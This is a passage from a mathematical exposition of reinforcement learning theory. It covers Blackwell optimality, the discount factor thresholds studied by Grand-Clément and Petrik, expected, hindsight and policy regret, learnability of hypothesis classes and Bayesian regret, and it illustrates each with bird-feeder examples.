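- V(s, γ) is the lowest expected L_γ that an agent can achieve starting from state s.
- Q(s, a, γ) is the lowest it can achieve if its first action is a.
- V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) are the limits of these as γ approaches 1. They always exist when the sets of states and actions are finite.
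- An action is Blackwell optimal in state s if it minimizes Q(s, a, γ) for every γ above some threshold γ_M.

The name refers to David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that such actions exist in every finite MDP.

A two-state version of the earlier feeder shows how this works. The easy lever still gives seeds half the time. The stiff lever gives none at first, but each use now has a 0.01 probability of loosening it, whereas before it came loose after exactly 100 uses. Once loose, it gives seeds 90% of the time. If the bird goes back to the easy lever, the other lever becomes stiff again.

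A bird that starts with the stiff lever and always uses the easy one has an expected L_γ of 0.5. If it perseveres with the stiff lever instead, its expected L_γ, which we can call W, satisfies

W = (1 − γ)·1 + γ·[0.01·0.1 + 0.99·W]

The first term is the loss in the current round. After that, the lever has come loose with probability 0.01, for a loss of 0.1 per round from then on, or else the bird is back where it started. Solving for W gives

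W = 1 − 0.009γ/(1 − 0.99γ)

This equals 0.5 at γ = 0.5/0.504, or about 0.9921, an effective horizon of 126 rounds. At γ = 0.99, perseverance has an L_γ of 0.552, so the bird should use the easy lever. At γ = 0.999, its L_γ is 0.182, so the bird should persevere. Perseverance remains better for every γ above this threshold, so γ_M is about 0.9921 in this example.

The limits alone don't determine the right action. Q⁰ is 0.1 for both levers, since a bird can use the easy lever once and then start to persevere, and the extra round adds no loss in the limit. But a bird that reasons this way in every round uses the easy lever forever, with a long-run loss of 0.5. Kosoy therefore distinguishes two sets of actions. The actions that minimize Q⁰ do no lasting damage, and here they include both levers. The Blackwell optimal actions are the best ones for an agent that plans far enough ahead, and here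 only perseverance qualifies.

The example also shows how much an agent loses from a mistake it can recover from. Kosoy bounds this loss at roughly (1 − γ)·t, where t is the steepest slope of V between the current γ and 1. In the example t is 90, because a stiff lever takes an expected 100 rounds to loosen and each of those rounds adds 0.9 more loss than a round with the loose lever. If a bird at γ = 0.9999 makes the lever stiff again by carelessly visiting the easy lever once, the bound on the loss is 0.009 and the exact loss is 0.00895.

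*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof of Blackwell's theorem. The proof needs to consider only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, because there is always an optimal policy among them.

1. For such a policy, L_γ from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as W is in the example.
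2. The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
3. A finite MDP has finitely many of these policies and finitely many states, so there is a last value of γ below 1 at which any two of them cross. Beyond it the ranking never changes, and a policy that is best there stays best.

The argument fails when there are infinitely many states. For the feeder from the previous section that rewards waiting, the best waiting time keeps growing with the horizon, so no single plan is best for all γ close to 1.

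### How close to 1 is close enough

Trying a few values of γ until the best policy stops changing is an unreliable way to find the threshold, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show. In one of their examples, the agent chooses once among three actions. The first is worth 1 at every γ, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second from 1/4 to 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 onwards. At γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, so a program that solved the problem there might return the third action, which is not optimal at any higher γ.

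They therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, which is 3/4 in this case. They also show that, with enough states, the optimal choice between two actions can switch any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A policy that is optimal at every γ between 0.9 and 0.999 may therefore stop being optimal at a higher γ.

A guarantee requires a bound on the last crossing. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a polynomial with integer coefficients that has both the crossing point and 1 among its roots. A known formula gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, which limits how close the crossing point can be to 1. The resulting bound holds for every finite MDP with rational entries, but it is extremely loose. For the two-state feeder, it guarantees the right policy only at effective horizons above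 about 2 · 10³⁷ rounds, although 126 are enough.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gets much closer by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. Its bound for the same feeder is about 11,000 rounds.

No method can bring the guarantee down to a modest horizon for all MDPs, because some thresholds are very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues show this with a chain of n states. The agent can stay at the start without loss or take a loss to try the chain. Each step along the chain succeeds with probability 1/M, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent reaches the last state, it receives a small gain in every round from then on. With 30 states, M = 2 and a loss per attempt equal to the later gain per round, trying the chain is worthwhile only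 at effective horizons of more than 500 million rounds.

The best policy can still be computed when the MDP is known. Some common algorithms take more steps as the effective horizon grows, but Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can solve the problem in time that grows only with the number of digits needed to write the horizon.

Denis warns that approximation is another danger. At γ = 0.993, just above the threshold for the two-state feeder, perseverance has an L_γ of 0.472 and the easy lever has 0.5. An algorithm that accepts any policy within 0.03 of the best might choose the easy lever, whose long-run loss is five times that of perseverance.

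The threshold also depends on the environment, which creates a further difficulty for a learner. If each use loosens the stiff lever with probability p, the effective horizon at the threshold is 1 + 5/(4p). This is 126 rounds for p = 0.01 and 12,501 for p = 0.0001. If the hypothesis class contains a feeder for every positive p, no γ is above all of their thresholds.

### A sequence of problems

Taking γ to 1 compares separate problems, each with its own fixed γ. The agent starts each problem in round 0 with no experience, and it does not become more patient as it gets older. A problem with a larger γ has a longer effective horizon and may require a different policy.

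*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) follows a single agent as it ages, comparing the average reward it has received so far with the discounted reward it can expect from now on. The effective horizon of the discount weights can change with the agent's age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, the average reward converges if and only if the discounted reward does, and their limits are equal.

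With a constant γ the horizon doesn't grow, and the discounted loss can differ from the plain average. On the losses 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the plain average tends to 1/2. But if a bird with γ = 0.99 recalculates its future L_γ in every round, the result alternates between 0.5025 and 0.4975, however old the bird is. If the bird always starts in round 0, L_γ tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

A horizon that grows with age can also lead an agent to decide badly. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* mentions this risk in a footnote, using a horizon equal to the square of the agent's age as its example. The same problem can arise with the feeder that rewards waiting, where the loss is 1/(n + 1) per round after a wait of n rounds. If a bird of age k minimizes its total loss over the next 4(k + 1)² rounds, then at age 9 it looks 400 rounds ahead. Opening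 the feeder now would give a total loss of 40, but waiting 10 more rounds would give 10 + 390/20 = 29.5, so it waits. At age 19 it looks 1,600 rounds ahead, and waiting is again better. This happens at every age, so the bird never opens the feeder and has a loss of 1 in every round. A bird that keeps γ fixed at 0.9999 opens it after about 100 rounds.

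## Expected regret relative to the best policy

A fixed limit on the loss can't separate good learners from bad ones, because the lowest achievable loss depends on the environment. With γ at 0.9999, the best plan for the feeder that rewards waiting has an L_γ of about 0.02. In the three-lever environment, no policy can bring the expected loss below 0.1, and at an empty feeder every policy has a loss of 1 in every round. If the limit were 0.2, no bird could meet it at an empty feeder, but a bird at a feeder with one lever that always gives seeds could go hungry in almost a fifth of all rounds and still meet it.

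Expected regret measures how far a policy falls short of what is possible in the same environment:

ER(π, μ, L_γ) = E[L_γ | π, μ] − min over π* of E[L_γ | π*, μ]

The first term is the expected discounted average loss of the policy π in the environment μ. The second is the lowest expected loss that any policy π* achieves in μ at the same γ. A policy that achieves this minimum is a best policy for μ.

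Suppose a bird feeder has two levers, with mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5 per round. The best policy always uses the first lever and has an expected loss of 0.3. A bird that picks a lever by a fair coin toss in every round has an expected loss of 0.4. Because these expected losses are the same in every round, the bird's regret is 0.1 at every γ. As Kosoy notes, the regret of a random policy in a bandit stays above some fixed positive amount unless all the actions are equally good.

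### What the subtraction removes

Suppose cold weather adds 0.2 to the bird's loss in every round. The levers now have mean losses of 0.5 and 0.7, and the coin-tossing bird has a mean loss of 0.6, so its regret is still 0.1. (Scaling the losses back to the range from 0 to 1 would divide every regret by 1.2.) Regret is the agent's expected loss minus the best policy's, so any loss that has the same expected value under every policy cancels.

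A fault that makes the bird's choices matter less does change the regret. If the feeder jams at random in half of all rounds, the mean losses are 0.65 and 0.75, and the coin-tossing bird's regret falls to 0.05.

Regret can converge even when the loss does not. Suppose the two-lever feeder follows the previous section's schedule, with blocks ending after 2, 4, 16, 256, … rounds. It works normally in the blocks where the loss was 0 and stays locked in those where it was 1. The best policy has an L_γ of 0.34 at an effective horizon of 4,096 rounds and 0.997 at about 16.8 million, and its L_γ keeps oscillating as γ approaches 1. A bird that tosses a coin for ten rounds and then stays on the better lever loses at most an extra 0.1 in each of those ten rounds. Its regret is therefore at most 1 − γ, which tends to zero. If the bird tosses the coin forever, its regret is 0.094 at the shorter horizon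 and 0.0004 at the longer one, and has no limit as γ approaches 1.

Expected regret is never negative, because π is itself one of the policies over which we take the minimum. A single run can still have a lower loss than the best policy's expected loss. For example, a bird on the worse lever has a one in 1,024 chance of getting seeds in all of its first ten rounds. Expected regret averages over such runs.

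Since the best policy can change with γ, a policy's regret can too. At the feeder whose stiff lever loosens after 100 uses, always using the easy lever has zero regret at γ = 0.99, but a regret of 0.5 − 0.186 = 0.314 at γ = 0.999.

### Why a best policy exists

The definition assumes that some policy achieves the lowest expected loss. Otherwise, expected losses might approach a lower bound that no policy reaches. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves that a best policy always exists when the sets of actions and observations are finite. In that case, at least one best policy is deterministic, meaning it assigns probability 1 to a single action after each history. The existence proof has three steps.

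1. The policies form a compact set. After each history, a policy gives a list of probabilities that add up to 1. For three levers, these lists form a triangle that includes its edges and corners. From any infinite sequence of policies, we can therefore select a subsequence whose probabilities converge after every history, and the limit is again a policy.
2. The expected loss is continuous. The rounds from n onwards have a combined weight of γⁿ, so two policies that behave identically for the first n rounds can differ by at most γⁿ in expected loss. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows. If a sequence of policies converges, its members eventually behave almost identically over any fixed number of rounds, so their expected losses converge to that of the limit.
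3. Take a sequence of policies whose expected losses approach the greatest lower bound. By the first step, some subsequence converges to a policy, and by the second, that policy's expected loss equals the bound.

Without discounting, the second step can fail. At the feeder that rewards waiting, the plan of waiting n rounds converges to the plan of waiting forever as n grows, because for any given round, every plan with a large enough n still waits in that round. The long-run average loss of waiting n rounds tends to 0, but waiting forever has a loss of 1. With discounting, waiting n rounds has an L_γ of 1 − γⁿ·n/(n + 1), which tends to 1 as n grows, and waiting forever also has a loss of 1.

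The first step needs a finite set of actions. If a bird could name any whole number n in round 0 and then had a loss of 1/(n + 1) in every round, no number would be best, whatever the value of γ.

### Counting regret in rounds

Dividing expected regret by 1 − γ gives the cumulative regret, measured in rounds' worth of loss. For the bird that tosses a coin forever, the cumulative regret is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. If the bird has a 1 − γ chance of dying after each round, the cumulative regret is the expected number of extra meals it misses over its life.

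Kosoy bounds regret on both scales for a learner that can ask an advisor for help. Up to a constant factor, its expected regret is at most (1 − γ)^(1/4) and its cumulative regret is at most (1 − γ)^(−3/4). The table sets the constant to 1 and compares these bounds with the regret of the coin-tossing bird.

| Effective horizon | Coin, expected regret | Coin, cumulative regret | Learner, expected regret | Learner, cumulative regret |
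|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ rounds | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ rounds | 0.1 | 10 million | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 10¹² rounds | 0.1 | 100 billion | 0.001 | 1 billion |

The learner's cumulative regret keeps growing, but it is a shrinking share of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). That share is the expected regret, so expected regret tends to 0 exactly when cumulative regret grows more slowly than 1/(1 − γ). When the number of rounds T is fixed, researchers usually ask for "sublinear" regret, meaning that the total grows more slowly than T.

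### Regret in hindsight

In much of the literature on games, "regret" means hindsight regret, also called external regret. This is how much less the agent would have lost by playing the best single action in every round against the same opponent moves. In a bandit, hindsight regret agrees with expected regret if the comparison uses the action with the lowest expected loss, because no action affects later rounds.

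The two measures can disagree completely when the opponent responds to the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose the agent's losses are as follows:

- 0 if it defects against a cooperator
- 0.25 if both cooperate
- 0.75 if both defect
- 1 if it cooperates against a defector

Defecting reduces the agent's loss in the current round by 0.25, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the game repeats forever against an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move.

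An agent that always defects has a loss of 0 in the first round and 0.75 in every later round. The opponent cooperates once and then always defects. No fixed action does better than defecting against those moves, so the agent's hindsight regret is zero. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent's loss would have been 0.25 in every round. Always cooperating is the best policy for any γ above 1/3.

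| Policy against tit-for-tat | L_γ | Hindsight regret | Expected regret (γ above 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.75γ | 0 | 0.75γ − 0.25 |
| Always cooperate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

As γ approaches 1, the expected regret of always defecting tends to 0.5. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, use the same game to warn against minimising short-term regret. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, report that earlier learning algorithms for choosing among strategies converged to mutual defection, whereas their own, which takes account of long-term effects on the opponent, can bring about cooperation.

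Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the hindsight benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent plays different ones. An algorithm can also lower its hindsight regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after a certain action, the opponent assigns every action in the next round a loss of 1, the highest possible. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action has almost no hindsight regret, even though it incurs the highest loss in nearly every round.

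### Policy regret

To fix this, Arora, Dekel and Tewari define policy regret. It is the agent's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had played some other sequence of actions from the start and the opponent had reacted to that sequence. Against tit-for-tat, the regret of always defecting is again 0.5 per round in the long run.

Policy regret is still a weaker criterion than expected regret if it compares the agent only with constant sequences, as it often does. In the example of the levers that work better after an absence, a bird that always uses the same lever does as well as any constant sequence, so its policy regret is zero. Its expected regret tends to 0.5, because the best policy alternates between levers.

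Even with constant sequences as the benchmark, no agent can keep its policy regret low against every opponent. The proof takes an action y that the agent plays in the first round with some positive probability p. If the agent starts with y, the opponent makes every later loss 1; otherwise, every later loss is 0. The expected policy regret over T rounds is about pT. The hindsight regret is zero, because the agent's later actions don't affect its losses.

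Arora, Dekel and Tewari get a positive result if the losses depend only on the agent's current action and its last m actions. An algorithm with low hindsight regret can then achieve low policy regret by holding each action for a batch of more than m rounds and learning only from the average loss in each batch. For tit-for-tat, m is 1. In batches of ten rounds, the average losses are:

| Previous batch | Cooperate in this batch | Defect in this batch |
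|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| Defected | 0.325 | 0.75 |

Cooperation now has the lower loss in both rows, so an algorithm that compares batches learns to cooperate. Even batches of two rounds are long enough. Poland and Hutter use a similar remedy, following one strategy at a time for longer and longer periods.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low policy regret and low hindsight regret can be incompatible. In its example, stated here in terms of losses, if the agent's last two actions were the same, repeating that action has a loss of 0.5 and switching has a loss of 0. If the last two actions differed, the next loss is 1 whatever the agent does. Every loss of 0 is therefore followed by a loss of 1, so no policy can have a long-run average loss below 0.5. Repeating one action forever achieves this average, but switching in any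 given round would have had a loss of 0 in that round, so the hindsight regret is 0.5 per round.

Arora and colleagues also show that this conflict disappears if both players use algorithms that have low hindsight regret and respond only slightly to the last few moves. That result doesn't cover tit-for-tat, which changes completely in response to a single move.

Under a more demanding benchmark, the comparison strategy can respond to the history, as the best policy in expected regret does. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) call their version Repeated Policy Regret in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate throughout, have linear hindsight regret but sublinear Repeated Policy Regret.

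Without further restrictions, Repeated Policy Regret is also linear in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that to avoid this, the comparison strategy must not change too quickly, and both it and the opponents' strategies must have imperfect memories. Limiting the number of rounds a player remembers isn't enough, because players can pass information forward through their own moves. For example, an opponent might defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. This opponent remembers only one round, but after a single defection it never cooperates again. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of earlier rounds fades exponentially.

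### Blackwell regret and panels of experts

Expected regret compares an agent with the best policy under the agent's own γ, so a short-sighted agent is compared with a short-sighted policy. In the two-state feeder from the previous section, a bird with γ = 0.99 that always uses the easy lever has zero expected regret. Denis proposes comparing such an agent with a Blackwell optimal policy instead. Blackwell regret is the difference in value between the Blackwell optimal policy and the agent's policy, calculated at the agent's γ or at the threshold from which the Blackwell optimal policy is best, whichever is larger.

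This definition can assign zero regret to a policy that is not Blackwell optimal. The threshold for the two-state feeder is about 0.9921, where both levers lead to the same L_γ of 0.5. The bird's Blackwell regret is therefore zero, although at γ = 0.999 its loss is 0.318 higher than the Blackwell optimal policy's. The same tie occurs in Denis's own example, where an agent can stay put for a tiny reward in every round or walk a long way to a place with a reward of 1. Using a discount factor slightly above the threshold would fix this.

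If the agent's γ is above the threshold, Blackwell regret equals expected regret, so in a finite MDP the two agree as γ approaches 1. In some infinite environments, such as the feeder that rewards waiting, no Blackwell optimal policy exists, but expected regret is still defined because it requires only that each γ have a best policy.

A benchmark can also be much weaker than the best policy. *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2009) compares an agent with a finite panel of experts, who may be advisers or fixed strategies. In one example, an investor chooses each week between options that pay if the stock market rises, options that pay if it falls, and cash. However the environment behaves, the expected discounted payoff of the paper's algorithm gets arbitrarily close to that of the best expert, or exceeds it, as the discount factor approaches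 1. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk don't try to match the best possible strategy, which they consider impossible without assumptions about the environment.

Their guarantee also applies from every round onwards, after any history. Expected regret is measured from round 0, so at a fixed γ it hardly restricts what the agent does much later. At γ = 0.99, a bird could use the best lever for 1,000 rounds and the worst one from then on, and its regret would be below 0.00005.

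The algorithm gives recent payoffs more weight than old ones so that it does well from every round onwards. Suppose the market rises for 1,000 weeks and then falls every week. An investor who weights all weeks equally has to wait another 1,000 weeks before the options on a fall have as good a record as the options on a rise.

The algorithm scores each expert by what its advice would have earned in the states that actually occurred, so it shares the weakness of hindsight regret. If its experts were "always cooperate" and "always defect", it would favour defection against tit-for-tat.

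### What the best policy knows

The best policy is based on the rule μ, which the agent doesn't know, so comparing the agent with it may seem unfair. Gelb calls this benchmark an "all-knowing" bird, but the bird knows only μ in advance. Like every policy, the best one depends only on the history, so the bird can't foresee when a lever will fail.

This limit matters because a learner may be unable to match a bird that foresees every outcome. If the levers with mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5 fail independently, such a bird would go hungry only when both failed, which happens in 15% of rounds. No learner could get its mean loss below 0.3, so its regret compared with this bird would always be at least 0.15. A learner can approach the best policy's loss of 0.3, though, because it only has to find out which lever is better.

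The objection is stronger when the agent has to choose before it can learn. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, describe a player, Alice, who doesn't know which of two partners she has. With one partner, her average payoff is 2 if she ever plays a certain action and 1 if she never does. With the other, the payoffs are reversed. Her best option is to choose at random with equal probabilities, which gives her an expected payoff of 1.5 with either partner and a regret of 0.5.

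If the hypothesis class contains both partners, no policy can bring the regret to zero with both, so Alice can't be blamed for this regret, and it doesn't show that another policy would have served her better. Her designer must either accept some regret or find grounds for excluding one of the partners.

### Rare disasters

A policy that risks catastrophe can have the same expected regret as one that doesn't. Suppose a careless bird can permanently jam the two-lever feeder. One bird jams it in round 0 with probability 0.01, which puts it at risk of starving, and otherwise always uses the better lever. Its expected regret is 0.01 · 0.7 = 0.007. Another bird avoids this risk because it never jams the feeder, but it uses the worse lever in 3.5% of rounds, which also gives an expected regret of 0.007.

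One reply is that the loss function should reflect how bad starvation is. If a round at a jammed feeder has a loss of 1 and an ordinary hungry round has a loss of 0.001, the first bird's regret is about 0.01 and the second's is 0.000007. This works only if the designer has foreseen the disaster and can quantify how bad it is.

If expected regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1, the probability of a disaster of any fixed size also tends to zero. We can measure the harm of each action by how much it raises the lowest expected loss still achievable, using the weight γᵗ in round t. With the original losses, jamming the feeder in round 0 does 0.7 of harm, while using the worse lever once in that round does only 0.2 · (1 − γ). The harm is never negative, and its expected total is the expected regret. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total is 0.5 or more is at most the expected regret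 divided by 0.5. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

The criterion allows the probability of jamming the feeder to fall slowly as the effective horizon grows. If that probability is 1 divided by the square root of the effective horizon, the bird satisfies the criterion but still has a 1% chance of jamming the feeder at a horizon of 10,000 rounds.

Many results bound the regret in an actual run as well as the expected regret. Poland and Hutter prove a bound on hindsight regret that fails after T rounds with probability at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bound fails for only finitely many T. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk add bounds on actual payoffs to their results on expected payoffs.

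Such bounds have to allow for chance variation in L_γ. For a bird that always uses the better of the two levers, L_γ typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.03 at γ = 0.99 and by about 0.003 at γ = 0.9999.

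## Learnability and regret averaged over a prior

A policy can have zero regret in one environment without learning anything. For example, "always step on Lever 1" has zero regret wherever Lever 1 is the best lever. The full criterion therefore requires a learner to do well in every environment the agent might be in, but only as γ approaches 1, because learning takes time.

A hypothesis class H is **learnable** if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every environment μ in H,

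ER(π_γ, μ, L_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The order of the clauses matters because the family is chosen first, and the same family has to work in every environment. If one could choose the family after seeing the environment, every class would be learnable, since the best policies for that environment have zero regret. The regret only has to vanish in the limit, so, as Gelb notes in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, no policy in the family has to be optimal in any environment.

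The limit means that for every environment and every tolerance ε, the regret stays below ε once γ is above some threshold, which may differ between environments. For example, the class could contain one two-state feeder for each p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, where p is the probability that the stiff lever comes loose at each use. A bird with an effective horizon of H rounds tries the stiff lever √H times and goes back to the easy one if the stiff one hasn't come loose.

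- At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the bird makes 100 attempts. If p is 0.001, the lever usually stays stiff, and the regret is about 0.3.
- At a horizon of 100 million rounds, the bird makes 10,000 attempts. That is nearly always enough if p is 0.001, but if p is one in ten million the regret is again about 0.3.

The regret tends to zero in each of these environments, so the bird learns the class. Yet at every long horizon there is some feeder where its regret is still about 0.3. A bird that persisted for a fixed share of its horizon would avoid these failures, but its persistence would add to its regret at feeders where the lever almost never comes loose.

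### Try each lever, then commit

The simplest learner is called explore-then-commit. Suppose a feeder has two levers with mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5, and the bird doesn't know which is which. It alternates between them until it has tried each 200 times, then always uses the one with the lower average loss.

The trial adds an average of 0.1 to the loss in each of its 400 rounds, so it adds 0.1 · (1 − γ⁴⁰⁰) to the discounted loss. This is 0.098 at γ = 0.99, 0.033 at γ = 0.999 and 0.004 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, the trial is four times as long as the effective horizon, so the bird does hardly better than one that tosses a coin forever.

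The worse lever also has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of having the better record after the trial, in which case the bird loses an extra 0.2 in every later round. This adds about 0.000004 to the expected regret, which doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, so strictly speaking the bird fails the criterion. The failure is larger if the levers are harder to tell apart. With mean losses of 0.30 and 0.31, the bird commits to the wrong lever 41% of the time, and its expected regret tends to 0.004.

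To meet the criterion, the trial must get longer as γ rises but take up a shrinking share of the horizon. Trying each lever √H times meets both requirements. The results for the levers with mean losses of 0.3 and 0.5 are as follows.

| Effective horizon | Tries of each lever | Cost of the trial | Chance of the wrong lever | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 10 | 0.018 | 18% | 0.048 |
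| 10,000 rounds | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.18% | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 1,000 | 0.0002 | negligible | 0.0002 |

At a horizon of a million rounds, the bird that always stops after 200 tries still does better, with a regret of about 0.00004. It does worse only when the horizon exceeds about 3 billion rounds. Besides the square root, any number of tries works if it grows without limit but more slowly than the horizon.

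### One policy for each γ, or one for all

The birds in the table follow different policies because each sets the length of its trial to suit its horizon. Gelb calls a class "non-anytime learnable" because the definition allows a different policy for each γ. The stricter, anytime version requires a single policy π for all γ, with regret that tends to zero in every environment.

Some classes meet the stricter standard. Suppose a bird's policy, which doesn't depend on γ, is to explore only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the levers in turn, and otherwise to use the lever with the best record. The bird tries each lever infinitely often, so the records approach the true averages. Exploration also takes up a smaller and smaller share of the rounds, with 1,000 explorations in the first million rounds and 10,000 in the first hundred million. The bird's plain average loss therefore tends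 to that of the best lever. As γ approaches 1, its L_γ tends to the same value, because L_γ is a weighted average of the plain averages in which the early ones count for less and less.

The feeder that rewards waiting shows how the two versions differ. If the bird opens it after n rounds, the loss is 1/(n + 1) per round from then on. The class containing only this feeder is learnable, as is any class with one member, because the family can consist of the best policy for each γ. The L_γ of these policies tends to 0. But no single policy used for every γ can bring the regret to zero. If the bird ever opens the feeder, its long-run loss is fixed above zero, and if it never does, its loss is 1 forever. Choosing the moment at random doesn't help, because the expected long-run loss is still positive.

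Kosoy uses the non-anytime version, which lets the agent plan using its own γ. This seems reasonable if γ expresses how much the agent cares about the future. If γ stands for a risk of death, it is a stronger assumption that the agent knows γ, because a bird, for example, may have no idea how long it is likely to live.

### Which classes are learnable

All bandits with a given number of levers form a learnable class. The bird that explores in rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on doesn't need to know anything about the seed probabilities, so it learns the class that contains every possible combination of them. This works because exploring does no lasting damage. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short run of mistakes adds much to the loss in any of its environments.

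Finite communicating MDPs fit this rule. If the agent reaches a bad state, some policy returns it to a better one in a finite number of rounds on average. The agent can also revisit each state as often as needed and try every action there, so it can estimate where each action leads.

In a partially observed MDP, the agent can't tell when it has returned to a state, which makes results hard to compare. One plan may do better than another only because the wheel behind the feeder was in a better position when the bird started. In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (2005), Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour solve this with an approximate reset, a strategy that leaves the agent in nearly the same situation wherever it began. They prove that such a strategy always exists.

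The feeder with the wheel has a simple reset. The bird can draw a number from 1 to 4 at random and step on Lever 3, which never gives seeds, that many times. The wheel turns one notch per round, so it is then equally likely to be in any of its four positions, wherever it started. If the bird ignores the number it drew, it can treat every such moment as the same starting point.

An agent that can reset can follow one plan for a long time, reset, follow another, and compare their average losses fairly. If the class of environments is finite, the agent needs to test only one plan for each environment. Even-Dar and colleagues give algorithms that need no reset and whose average reward comes close to the best possible in any connected POMDP. Classes of finite communicating POMDPs are therefore learnable.

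Other classes are not learnable. Even a class of two environments can be unlearnable if a wrong first move does permanent damage and the agent can't tell in advance which move that is.

### From finite classes to countable ones

If every finite subset of a countable class of environments is learnable, so is the whole class. The proof constructs the required family by having the agent handle more environments as its horizon grows.

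1. Number the environments μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. By assumption, for each n there is a family of policies that learns the first n of them. Call its members π_γ(n).
2. At each γ, look at the values of n up to 1/(1 − γ). Let f(γ) be the largest of them for which π_γ(n) has a regret below 1/n in all of the first n environments. If there is none, let f(γ) be 1.
3. f(γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To see this, take any number M. The family for the first M environments learns them, so each has a threshold for γ above which the regret is below 1/M. There are only M thresholds, so one of them is the highest. Once γ is above it, and the effective horizon is at least M, f(γ) is at least M.
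4. At each γ, the agent follows π_γ(n) with n = f(γ). Take any environment μ_k and any tolerance ε. When γ is close enough to 1, f(γ) is larger than both k and 1/ε. From then on, μ_k is among the environments that the policy covers, and the regret there is below 1/f(γ), which is less than ε.

For example, suppose that the policies for the first n environments bring the regret below 1/n once the horizon reaches 1,000 · n² rounds. At a horizon of 100,000 rounds, the agent prepares for the first 10 environments, and at 10 million rounds it prepares for the first 100. It ignores the 50th environment until the horizon reaches 2.5 million rounds. This does no harm in the limit, but the order of the list matters at any particular horizon.

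The proof requires that the environments can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and the theorem fails for some larger classes. Suppose that exactly one of two levers gives seeds in each round, according to a fixed, endless list of 1s and 2s that the bird can't see. Each possible list is a separate environment, and the best policy for that environment never has a loss. If there are only eight possible lists, the bird can follow the majority of those that fit its experience so far. Every mistake rules out at least half of the remaining lists, so the bird makes at most three mistakes and its regret is at most 3 · (1 − γ). The same method works for any finite number of lists, and with a million lists the bird makes at most 19 mistakes.

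The class of all endless lists is not learnable, although every finite subset of it is. Suppose we draw a list by tossing a fair coin for each entry. The past entries give no information about the next one, so every policy has an expected loss of 1/2, and its regret averaged over the lists is 1/2 at every γ. If some family of policies had regret tending to zero for each list, this average would also tend to zero, which is impossible. The lists that a computer program could print form a countable class, since one can number the programs, so by the theorem this class is learnable.

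### Averaging over a prior

Let ζ(μ) be the weight that a prior ζ gives to the environment μ. The Bayesian regret of a policy is the average of its expected regrets with these weights:

BR(π, ζ, L_γ) = Σ ζ(μ) · ER(π, μ, L_γ)

Averaging regret over the prior gives each policy a single score rather than one regret per environment. A policy with the lowest score is Bayes-optimal for that prior and γ. One can find such a policy by minimising average loss instead, because the best policy's loss in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does.

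Gelb shows that one can treat a prior over environments as a single environment, called the Bayes mixture. The probability it gives each observation is the average of the environments' probabilities, weighted by how plausible each environment is after the history so far. The seed probabilities of 0.49 and 0.61 that the bird worked out after two rounds on Lever 1 come from such a mixture. A Bayes-optimal policy is a best policy for the mixture, and since every environment has a best policy, every prior has a Bayes-optimal policy.

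A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every environment in the class a positive weight. For a countable class with such a prior, the Bayesian regret of a family of policies tends to zero if and only if its regret tends to zero in every environment.

**From the average to each environment.** Regrets are never negative, so ζ(μ) · ER(π, μ, L_γ) can't exceed the whole sum. Dividing by the weight gives

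ER(π, μ, L_γ) ≤ BR(π, ζ, L_γ) / ζ(μ).

If the Bayesian regret tends to zero, the right side does too, because the weight is a fixed positive number.

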